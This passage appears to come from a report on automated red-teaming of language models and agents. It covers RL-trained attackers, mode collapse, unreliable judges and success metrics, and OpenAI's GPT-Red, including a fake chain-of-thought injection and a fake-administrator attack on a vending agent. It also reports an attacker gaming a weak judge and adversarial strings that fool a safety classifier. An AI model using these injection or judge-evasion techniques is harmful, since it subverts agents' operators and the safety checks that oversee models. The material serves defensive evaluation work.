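The attackers described so far use a language model without further training. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce attacks like the ones that succeeded.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA set out to build an attacker that accepts any goal in plain language. They took goals from garak and trained the attacker on some, such as making the target produce insults, threats or Windows 10 product keys. They held back others, mostly about code, including malware and programs that import nonexistent software packages. The attacker was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that had already had safety training.

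A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote specific examples of each goal and ways of disguising a request. Combining these gave 36,220 training prompts, each asking for an attack that used one disguise to pursue one example. The larger model also wrote five yes-or-no questions per goal for the judge. In the best-performing setup, the attacker's reward was 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output with no readable attack.

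The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attacks written for the same prompt, in this case five. Each attack with reward r gets an advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of five readable attacks succeeds, the mean score is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The success gets an advantage of +2 and each failure gets −0.5. Training then makes the successful attack more likely and the others less likely. If all five fail with the same score, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group, so an attacker can't be trained against a target that resists every attack.

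On the kinds of goals used in training, the success rate rose from 33.9% for the untrained model to 85%. On the held-back goals it rose from 20.9% to 29.4%, and another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8%. The held-back results are a better guide to how the attacker would handle a company's own goals, because they were scored by garak's detectors, while the 85% came from the same generated questions that determined the rewards in training.

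The experiment has other limits. Each result comes from a single run, and the final tests covered only two small open models and no agents. The best version went through the training data three times, but success on some held-back goals had peaked earlier, a sign of overfitting. On some held-back goals, both the trained and untrained models scored zero because their prompts no longer matched what the detector checked for.

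In an earlier experiment, the team trained an attacker on malware alone, using as the judge a garak detector that only checked whether the reply contained code. The attacker learned to ask for a vague, harmless-sounding script, which raised its score whether or not the reply contained malware. If the five-person company trained an attacker to obtain refunds, the judge would have to check the test ledger. Otherwise the attacker might learn to elicit emails that only mention refunds.

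### Mode collapse

An attacker rewarded only for success gains nothing by trying something new once it has a trick that works. The result is mode collapse, which *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes as an attacker producing a single high-reward attack with high probability. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reported that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that didn't work.

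Tava measured the collapse in three runs that trained the Qwen2.5-14B attacker with GRPO while also training Phi-4-mini to refuse the attacks that had worked. An embedding model converted each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and variety was the average distance between the lists for attacks on the same goal. After 24 updates to the attacker, variety had fallen by 37% to 39%, while first-attempt success had risen from at most 4% of goals to between 58% and 85%. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end.

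Some of the lost variety is due to the attacks getting longer. Among attacks of similar length, variety fell by 28% to 32%. Tava stopped the training early after seeing interim results, which may make the findings look firmer than they are.

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) then investigated why attacks become less varied. Attacks that resembled earlier successes had a success rate 10 to 15 percentage points higher than those that resembled earlier failures, and rewarding only success appears to have reinforced them. After 12 updates, variety fell to 50% of its starting level when the target stayed fixed, compared with 89% when the target was also learning. Each condition had only one run. Still, a small developer's agent normally stays fixed during a test, so the attacks on it may quickly become less varied.

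A collapsed attacker could reach a 90% success rate on the refund agent using a single trick. Once the company blocked that trick, the saved attacks would all fail and the agent would look safe, although nobody had tried any other kind of attack.

Several groups have changed the reward to keep attackers from repeating the same successful attack. OpenAI added a bonus for attacks that differed from past attempts. *Stable-GFlowNet* trains the attacker to use each attack in proportion to its reward. If the only two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6, the attacker should use them 60% and 40% of the time, instead of always choosing the first.

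Variety is easy to produce if the attacks don't have to work, so Song and colleagues give their variety bonus only to attacks that already work well enough. One part of the bonus favours strategies that the attacker rarely uses in its other attempts on the same goal. Another favours new wording and framing. It removes the subject matter from the attacks' embeddings before measuring the distance between them, because attacks on the same subject otherwise look alike whatever technique they use. In a small test on 30 goals, dropping the requirement that attacks work raised the variety score from 0.26 to 0.32 but cut first-attempt success from 67% to 41%.

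The CoFiBreak attacker trained only against Llama-3.1-8B. When its attacks were replayed against Claude Opus 4.6, they succeeded within ten tries on 71% of the goals in one benchmark, compared with 36% for Crescendo, the next best attacker. On the same benchmark, CoFiBreak's variety score was about twice that of SEMA, an attacker trained only for success, but SEMA did better against GPT-5-mini, by 27% to 20%. The most common successful strategy was fictional framing against GPT-5-mini and step-by-step questioning against Claude Opus 4.6, so an attacker that had learned to use only one of these strategies could miss the other model's weakness.

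These bonuses can also disrupt training. When Padmakumar and colleagues added one, training collapsed in one setup and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. In another setup, the bonus improved both variety and success on new goals.

### An agent that assembles the whole test

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, published in May 2026, describes an agent that chooses among these attack methods based on a plain-language request. It also picks disguises and judges, writes a script that combines them with the chosen attacks, runs the script and produces a report. All three authors work at Dreadnode, the company whose platform runs the agent. Users need access to the platform and pay for computing and storage.

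In the paper's demonstration, the agent attacked Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, with 68 goals involving harmful or biased content. It ran 674 attacks, totaling 7,727 trials, in about three hours. The reported attack success rate is 85%, but the paper's own breakdown gives a lower figure.

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
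| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

The 85% headline rate matches the 573 "findings" the platform recorded from the 674 attacks, which is the sum of 421 full and partial jailbreaks and 152 low-severity findings. The rate therefore appears to count 152 refusals as successes.

The comparison between methods has problems too:

| Method | Reported success rate | Average trials per goal |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | 100% | 8.6 |
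| Crescendo | 100% | 9.4 |
| TAP | 96% | 25.4 |

These three rates are all above 85%, so 85% can't be their average. They must count something else, perhaps goals instead of attacks. TAP also used almost three times as many trials per goal as the other two, so the success rates don't show most of the difference in efficiency. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats a success rate as an estimate of a quantity that the tester has to define by stating the threat. Comparing rates that estimate different quantities doesn't show which attack is stronger.

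Kimi K2 wrote the attacks and also judged the results, so any blind spot it has could affect both. The paper acknowledges that the agent's choice of methods was not formally compared with an expert's. The demonstration had no human team to compare against, so it did not test the subtitle's claim of cutting the work "from weeks to hours". It does show that someone who writes no code can run a large test of a bare model in an afternoon.

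Applications with tools may be harder to break. *GreyZone* (2026) tried four automated red-teaming services, including Promptfoo, on ten agent applications with 46 attack scenarios, and checked the applications' actual state for violations. Between them, the four services succeeded in 18 of the 46 scenarios.

### What each method demands

| Method | Skill | Computing | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
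| Repeated sampling | Writing goals and choosing a judge | Many cheap model calls | Replies |
| Prompted refinement | The same, plus instructions for the attacker model | About 11 calls and 27,000 tokens per attack for Crescendo | Replies; the target's own session helps |
| Tree search | The same, plus limits on the number of branches | Often more trials per goal | Replies |
| Search for variety | Deciding which kinds of attack to cover | Enough trials to cover each kind | Replies |
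| Reinforcement learning | Machine-learning engineering | From one high-end graphics processor (GPU) in Tava's study to 16 in NVIDIA's | Tens or hundreds of thousands of replies |

The five-person company could manage everything in the table except the last row. NVIDIA's training took about 15 hours per pass through the data on 16 GPUs. Three passes take 720 GPU-hours, or $2,160 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. With five attacks per prompt, three passes also require about 540,000 replies from the target.

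Prompted attacks are much cheaper to start with. Song and colleagues counted about 26,500 tokens per Crescendo attack, including the calls to the target and judge. Even at $5 per million tokens, a thousand attacks would cost about $133. The company would need to run roughly 16,000 attacks before training its own attacker became cheaper, not counting the engineer's time.

The company could also download an attacker that someone else has trained. Song and colleagues used published versions of SEMA, ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1. On a local machine, SEMA writes an attack in less than a tenth of a second, using about 760 tokens. These attackers were trained to elicit dangerous text, so they are better suited to checking whether a model's refusals have been damaged than to testing whether it follows refund rules.

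A prompted attacker may refuse to write attacks if the model has strong safety training. Diao and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker model with weaker safety training. The company should count the attacker's refusals separately, since they provide no evidence about the target.

For the refund rules, the company could start by sampling attacks on its own goals, then run PyRIT's refinement or tree search, using the test ledger to check which attacks succeed. To keep the attacks from collapsing into one type without training anything, it can run separate batches, each limited to one kind of attack. One batch might hide instructions in attachments, another might make false claims about identity, and a third might build up a request over several emails. If one batch breaks the agent, the company should still run the others.

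## How far can a test report be trusted?

Suppose the five-person company runs 1,000 attacks on its refund agent and the report lists 67 failures, an attack success rate of 6.7%. Some of those 67 will be mistakes by the judge. If the agent fails on 2% of attacks, there are 20 real failures and 980 safe replies. A judge that catches 90% of failures finds 18 of the 20. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the safe replies, it adds 49 false alarms, bringing the total to 67.

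| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe reply | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 27% of the flagged replies are real failures, and the reported failure rate is more than three times the true one. Yet this judge classifies 949 out of 1,000 replies correctly. A judge that passed every reply would classify 980 correctly, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when failures are rare.

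Three other figures are more useful. The catch rate is the share of real failures that the judge flags, here 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe replies that it flags, here 5%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and it depends on how often the target fails as well as on the judge. If an agent failed half the time, the same judge's precision would be about 95%.

### How judges go wrong

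Because word-matching judges ignore meaning, they can count failed attacks as successes and miss attacks that worked. Early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful whenever the reply didn't start with a stock refusal phrase. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out that a reply can omit the refusal and still contain nothing useful. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, give examples of missed attacks. One judge treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a model that had offered to produce unethical content, and another missed a successful attack because the reply left out a colon.

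A model judge can use context but may misapply its instructions. In another of Brokman's examples, the target gave two answers to one question, a refusal and a harmful reply. The judge identified the harmful content but still marked the attack as failed, on the grounds that any refusal meant failure.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges on 596 replies, each labelled by three people. One was the HarmBench safety benchmark's classifier, which was trained for the task. It caught 97% of the harmful replies, and 84% of its flags were correct. The other three, small general-purpose models prompted to grade, caught between 6% and 65%. Gao then added one sentence of polite refusal to the start of replies that each judge had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful text unchanged. This changed 39% to 88% of the prompted models' verdicts to "safe", compared with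 0.4% of the classifier's. For two of the prompted models, this test covered only 16 and 47 replies. Gao also didn't tune the grading prompts, so better prompts might improve the results. Still, adding a polite refusal to a harmful reply can evidently cause small model judges, as well as word lists, to mark it safe.

A company that wants to run a free judge on its own machine will probably pick a model of about this size. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight judges the same replies and grading instructions. Each judge sorted 900 replies from each of two target models into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The table shows the share that each judge called compliance.

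| Judge | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B labelled none of the replies in the second set as compliant, yet it agreed with the study's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of them, because most were refusals, which are easy to recognise. The small judges usually labelled compliant answers as "evasion", especially when the attack had presented the request as fiction or as a question about the past. Human raters, on a small sample, put compliance at 27% and 28%, higher than any of the eight judges did. Bin Safi didn't test trained classifiers, or prompts that ask the judge to reason before answering, and either might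 avoid the problem. A buyer can check for it at no cost by asking for the number of replies in each category. If the counts show 180 evasions and no compliance, the buyer has reason to read the evasions.

Other judges err in the opposite direction. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found that model judges tended to call safe replies unsafe, and it dropped one of its twelve attacks from the results because of a limitation in the judging. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, the safety classifier Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. GPT-4.1-mini raised far fewer false alarms but agreed less with human labels. Unless someone has measured the judge's errors, a buyer can't tell whether a reported rate is too high or too low.

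### The 2024 comparison of four scanners

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu checked the judges inside the scanners. They ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval against Llama 3 8B, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. CyberSecEval concentrates on models that write code. The scanners sent about 5,000 prompts in total, and the researchers labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand.

Garak misjudged 37% of successful attacks, the highest rate among the scanners. PyRIT and Giskard, which relied more on model judges, were more reliable on average. Some margins of error were larger than the results. For example, CyberSecEval's reported success rate for code attacks on Command R was 10%, with a margin of error of 19 points. The comparison between tools is rough because each ran its own attacks, and PyRIT's multi-turn test had only 20 prompts.

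These results are out of date. The team tested garak 0.9, and NVIDIA has since rewritten many of the tool's probes and begun to measure its detectors' errors, so the 37% figure can't be assumed to hold for the current version. There is no obvious newer figure to replace it, because later studies have mostly examined judges on their own.

Some judges now agree closely with human labels. Mu used two sets of human-labelled replies to test six judges that recur in jailbreak research. The best, JADES, breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other, with false-alarm rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed on 85.5% of the second set. A judge that called every attack a failure would have agreed on 78%, because only 73 of the 330 replies in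 that set were successful jailbreaks. About a third of the replies that JailbreakBench's judge flagged as successful jailbreaks were not. Mu's results may overstate JADES's accuracy, because its creators also built one of the two sets. The replies also came from models that are now old.

### The 2026 audit of model judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concluded much more harshly that model judges do little better than chance on the replies that attacks produce. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open-weight models, both directly and through four kinds of attack. One judge, StrongREJECT, scored the replies. People then labelled replies that it had flagged from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. The researchers compared four other judges' verdicts with these human labels.

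Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the number of labelled replies as both 6,642 and 6,442, but the two batches, of 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642. It also describes 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which swaps the percentages. The paper's remark that higher harm scores were rarer supports the counts. If the counts are right, people judged nearly four in five of the labelled replies harmless, although StrongREJECT had flagged them all.

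The main accuracy test used 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy stayed low when the researchers changed the score at which a judge flags a reply, and when they combined judges. On some requests, almost all the judges agreed on the wrong answer.

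One of the four judges was the HarmBench classifier, which was 90% accurate in Gao's study and 88% accurate on one of Mu's sets. In this audit, its accuracy was as low as 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests. Much of the gap probably arises because people labelled only the replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. If 90% of the replies in a test are plain refusals, a judge that gets all of those right and only half of the other replies right is still 95% accurate overall.

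Selection may not explain everything, since one of Mu's sets also excluded refusals. The labelling rules matter too, because the audit counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked. The audit also can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed. It is best read as evidence about hard cases that one judge has already flagged. A company has to sort through these cases after a scan, and a second model judge may not help much.

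### Attacks that succeed by fooling the judge

Repeating an attack raises the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of a real success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, an attack that collects 100 safe replies has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of at least one false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance is over 99%. A tester who stops at the first flag will record a successful attack even though every reply was safe.

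The audit found this effect in Best-of-N, an attack that retries a request up to 10,000 times with small random changes. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision for that attack. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

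An attack can also be designed to fool the judge. Gao used the HarmBench classifier's weights to compute a short string of nonsense that lowered a harmful reply's score when added to it. This got 21 of 30 harmful replies past the classifier. An ordinary vendor has little reason to do this, but an automated attacker that learns from a judge's verdicts can pick up similar tricks without being designed to.

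### Success rates that can't be compared

Vendors often claim that their product cut the attack success rate, or that their attacks succeed more often than a rival's. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by researchers at Microsoft, sets two conditions for such claims: the two rates must measure the same thing, and each must measure it accurately.

A difference in the number of attempts is enough to violate the first condition. In one published comparison, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of goals with 392 tries at each, and an older one succeeded on 31% with a single try at each. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The Microsoft researchers also sent Llama 2 7B harmful requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies more random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the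 requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though that study used a different judge.

The choice of goals also matters. The researchers examined ten prompts that the earlier study had listed as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that a helpful answer would clearly break the policy for only one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would be clearly acceptable for two. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about a model's safety.

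Judge error can break the second condition even when the tester uses the same judge throughout. In the researchers' example, two systems both fail on exactly half of the attacks, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe replies, so the reported failure rate is 60%. For the second system, it catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe replies, so the reported rate is 46%.

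Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking of models. The paper cites a test in which a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%. A developer choosing the more resistant model would have picked Haiku using the first judge's scores and Sonnet using the second's.

The problem is milder when the five-person company compares its model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes how the model writes, and the judge may grade the new style less accurately, so the company should check some replies from both versions by hand. The objection doesn't apply to red-teaming that only looks for examples, as the paper itself says. If a single email gets an improper refund out of the agent, the company has a flaw to fix, whatever the success rate.

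### What a clean result rules out

If a report shows no failures in 300 attempts, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so at 95% confidence the result does not rule out a failure rate of up to about 1%. A customer who can send 100 emails would then have a 63% chance of getting at least one improper refund.

The 1% limit assumes that the 300 attempts were independent. By default, garak generates five replies to each prompt, so 300 attempts use only 60 prompts, and attempts with the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test amounts to 60 independent trials, which would allow a failure rate of nearly 5%. The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Three hundred harmless replies to encoded text provide no evidence about how the model would respond to an instruction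 hidden in an attachment.

Relying on a clean result also means assuming that the judge would have noticed a failure. If the judge catches 90% of failures, the limit rises only from 1% to 1.1%, but if it catches 20%, the limit rises to 5%. A judge this weak is quite possible for an agent that handles transactions. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model judge on agents of this kind in real use and found that it caught about a fifth of the known patterns of defect. The paper estimates that if that judge reported defects in 10% of cases, the true share might be anywhere from 29% to 56%. It treats this as a rough illustration, because it measured the catch rate by type of defect and the reported rate by conversational turn. In one case the judge reported no defects, and no correction can recover the true rate from zero reports.

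### Correcting a reported rate

When the report does contain failures, a buyer who knows the judge's errors can estimate the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard formula, which can be written as

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the refund agent, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the 2% in the example.

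The formula works only if the error rates are accurate. Suppose the company estimates the false-alarm rate by checking 200 safe replies and finds that the judge flagged ten. The estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7% to 9%. Over that range, the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 4.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to include this uncertainty in the final result's confidence interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

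Few testers publish the error rates that the formula needs. An exception is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI. FAR.AI staff labelled 600 replies by hand, with two people independently labelling a fifth of them. The automated judge agreed with the final labels on 89% of the replies. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones (33% in biology). With those error rates, the formula would correct a reported success rate of 10% to 10.4%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. It would correct a reported 50% to 64%.

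With only 67 flags, the company doesn't need the formula to remove false alarms. One person can read them all in a little over an hour and find the 18 real failures. The two missed failures are much harder to find, because a random sample of 100 from the 933 replies that passed would contain neither of them about 80% of the time. The company can better measure the catch rate by giving the judge known failures. For refunds, the test ledger supplies these automatically. For leaked addresses or dangerous advice, somebody has to write or collect the examples.

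### What to ask of any report

A buyer can judge most reports by asking for five things:

- The judge. The report should give the exact model or word list, along with the full grading instructions and the number of replies in each category. "AI-based evaluation" is not an answer.
- Its measured error. The buyer needs the catch rate and the false-alarm rate on replies from this system, or at least from a similar one. A single accuracy figure from the judge's original paper is not enough.
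- The attempts per goal. The report should state how many tries each goal received, whether one success was enough, and whether the percentage refers to attacks or goals.
- The system version. This includes the model, its instructions, its tools and its guardrails, with the date of the test. Timm and colleagues found ten jailbreaks that worked reliably for biology requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the number in each of the other four areas they tested stayed about the same or rose.
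- A hand-checked sample. The tester should supply the full text of some flagged replies and some that passed, chosen at random, with a person's verdict on each. The buyer should then read 20 or 30 of them, because the people who wrote the refund rules are better placed than any outside judge to say whether the agent broke them.

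## Can automated attackers match expert human red teams?

Red-teamers spend part of their time pursuing a specific goal in a specific setting, such as getting the refund agent to pay out on somebody else's order. They spend the rest looking for kinds of failure that nobody has specified. For example, a tester might turn on an out-of-office reply and find that the agent and the auto-reply answer each other for twenty rounds, until the agent offers a refund to settle the complaint. The five-person company has nothing like this on its list, so an attacker working through the list would never look for it.

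Automated attackers now equal or beat most people at reaching stated goals. There is much less evidence on how well they discover new failures, because the main comparisons with people gave both sides their goals in advance.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

The best result for machines comes from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models and announced on 15 July 2026. It started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and learned by self-play, which means that the attacker and its targets trained against each other. *GPT-Red* puts the computing power at roughly what OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models, far beyond the budgets of the trained attackers described earlier. Each round of training went through these steps:

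1. The training program chose a task, such as answering a question from a folder of files, and a defender, the model that had to do the task.
2. It chose one place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or a single search result. It also gave GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send out private data.
3. GPT-Red drafted an attack, tried it on the defender, looked at the result and revised the draft. It could do this several times before submitting a final version.
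4. Automatic checks rejected any attack that broke the rules, for example by changing text that a real outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earned no reward.
5. The defender came across the final attack while doing its task.
6. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack reached its goal. The defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its task, so it couldn't do well simply by refusing to work.
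7. Reinforcement learning updated both models.

Once the defenders learned to block one attack, GPT-Red had to find another to keep earning rewards. In early experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red often ended up using a narrow set of attacks. OpenAI got more varied attacks by using many defenders that were strong against different attacks, which gave GPT-Red an incentive to find each one's weakness.

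### What the 84% and the 13% measure

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a replica of a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with several AI laboratories and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest, in which people hid instructions in emails, web pages and files that an agent would read. OpenAI used GPT-5.1 as the target and scenarios that GPT-Red had not been trained on. Its *GPT-Red* announcement reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

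OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 as an attacker, using a prompt but no special training. It did about as well as the human red-teamers when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and significantly better when it could query the target first. So some of the automated attacker's advantage comes from being able to test attacks on the target beforehand.

Anyone could enter the contest, and 464 people with varying experience competed for $40,000 in prizes. The 50 most active made about 88% of the attempts. Human and automated attackers could both see the result of an attack and try again, but their conditions differed in other ways.

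| | Contestants | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Their own experience | Large-scale training against OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5 |
| Knowledge of the target | A random name in place of the model's | Practice on models from the same family |
| View of the task | The whole conversation so far and the exact action to cause | In training, usually the latest user message and the text to be altered |
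| Feedback | The agent's actions and reply | The same, often with the probability of each token and comments from model judges |

In 34 of the 41 scenarios, contestants also had to satisfy a model judge that the agent's final reply gave the user no hint of the attack. OpenAI's paper doesn't mention this requirement for GPT-Red, and its text doesn't state how many queries GPT-Red needed to reach 84%.

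It is unclear what the 13% measures. OpenAI's wording suggests that it is the share of scenarios people broke, but the contest's records imply a higher share. Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, and their collection contains 109 against GPT-5.1. Those must come from at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. OpenAI's wording could still be right if its replica left out most of the scenarios that the contestants broke. The 13% can't be the contest's success rate per attempt, because that was no higher than 8.5% for any model.

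OpenAI's paper describes the human result as an average attack success rate. This most likely means that OpenAI ran the collected human attacks on GPT-5.1 and 13% of them worked. If OpenAI used the whole collection of 2,679 attacks, all but 109 had first succeeded against other models, and many of those would naturally fail on GPT-5.1.

An average success rate like this is a poor guide to what a group can achieve. If each attack had a 13% chance of success, thirteen independent attacks on the same scenario would have an 84% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87^13). Attacks on one scenario aren't really independent, so a group would need more than thirteen to reach 84%, but the contestants had many more tries than that.

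The result is still impressive because GPT-Red broke most of the scenarios on a model from one of the two families that contestants had found hardest to attack. It shows that a trained attacker with a chance to rehearse does far better than the average human attack, but GPT-Red might not beat the best contestants, who could also rehearse.

### New attacks and new failures

OpenAI cautions in a footnote that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed.

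GPT-Red finds new ways to attack. OpenAI's main example is the "fake chain of thought", in which the attacker plants text that looks like the target's own reasoning, and the target acts on the planted conclusions as if they were its own. An early version of GPT-Red found a form of this attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI considers the attack to have been new when GPT-Red found it, though it acknowledges in its paper that outside researchers found it at around the same time.

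Human contestants had found a similar attack. Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to sort the human attacks into 27 strategies, and fake chain of thought had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. The human versions may have been cruder than GPT-Red's. The example therefore shows that a machine can find a style of attack by itself, but not that it can find styles that people miss.

Even when an automated attacker finds a new style of attack, it is pursuing a goal it was given. OpenAI set GPT-Red the goal of stealing data or running a harmful command, and GPT-Red found ways to do it. The out-of-office loop is a different sort of discovery, because the tester finds a failure that nobody had listed as a goal.

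OpenAI's test on a real business shows how much an automated attacker can do once it is given goals. Andon Labs had built an agent to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it set prices, ordered stock and talked to customers. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three objectives: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three on the live agent, using a message made to look as if it came from a trusted administrator. The refund agent also handles money and reads messages from strangers, so it could well be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

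In another test, GPT-Red and a prompted GPT-5.5 tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

The five-person company can't use GPT-Red. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that OpenAI will not release it, to keep its attack skills out of the public's hands. OpenAI still uses human testers, including outside ones. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks in images and attacks that unfold over a conversation. A dishonest customer would probably write several emails, so the company needs to test conversations as well as single messages.

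Customers who rent newer OpenAI models benefit from GPT-Red indirectly. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate on the contest scenarios then fell below 4%. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack that OpenAI replayed from the contest (one apparent success proved to be a grading error). But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's style of attack, and the human attacks were a fixed list written for older models, so neither result shows how well GPT-5.6 would resist skilled people who were free to adapt.

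### People with and without scripts

An older and larger dataset comes from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking language models. In most of its challenges, the user tries to make a model reveal a secret string. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, made between February 2024 and March 2025. Counting each pairing of a user and a challenge as one case, it found that users who worked by hand solved the challenge in 47.6% of cases, and users who automated at least some of their work did so in 69.5%.

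| Approach | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automated and by hand | 187 | 63.1% |
| All with some automation | 347 | 69.5% |

"Automation" here mostly meant a script that the user had written or adapted, so Crucible compares people who used programs with people who didn't. The difference may also come more from persistence than from method. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones eight. About 2% of all attempts succeeded. At that rate, eight independent attempts would have a 15% chance of at least one success, while 472 would almost certainly produce one. This estimate ignores how widely the challenges varied in difficulty, but the number of attempts alone could account for much of the gap.

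How the researchers identified automation makes this problem worse. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and language models for less obvious cases. Someone who gave up after three tries would therefore normally count as a manual failure.

Users also chose their own method, and only about one case in twenty involved automation. People who can write an attack script are probably more skilled and more determined than the average visitor, which would make automation look more effective than it is. But as Mulla and colleagues point out, people have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so they tended to use scripts on the harder challenges, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

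People who succeeded by hand were often quicker, with a median solving time of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automation. The paper gives this as 5.2 times faster, but its medians work out to nearly eight. One user got the secret on the twelfth try by turning the request into a guessing game. A script aimed at a database needed 614 attempts, and a person would probably have given up long before that.

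Mulla and colleagues conclude that people are better at creative leaps and scripts at systematic search. This is plausible, but their evidence for it is weak. People were much faster than scripts on one challenge that they class as systematic search, taking 3.9 minutes against 25.8. They also report a manual solving time for the database challenge, although their own table shows that nobody solved it by hand.

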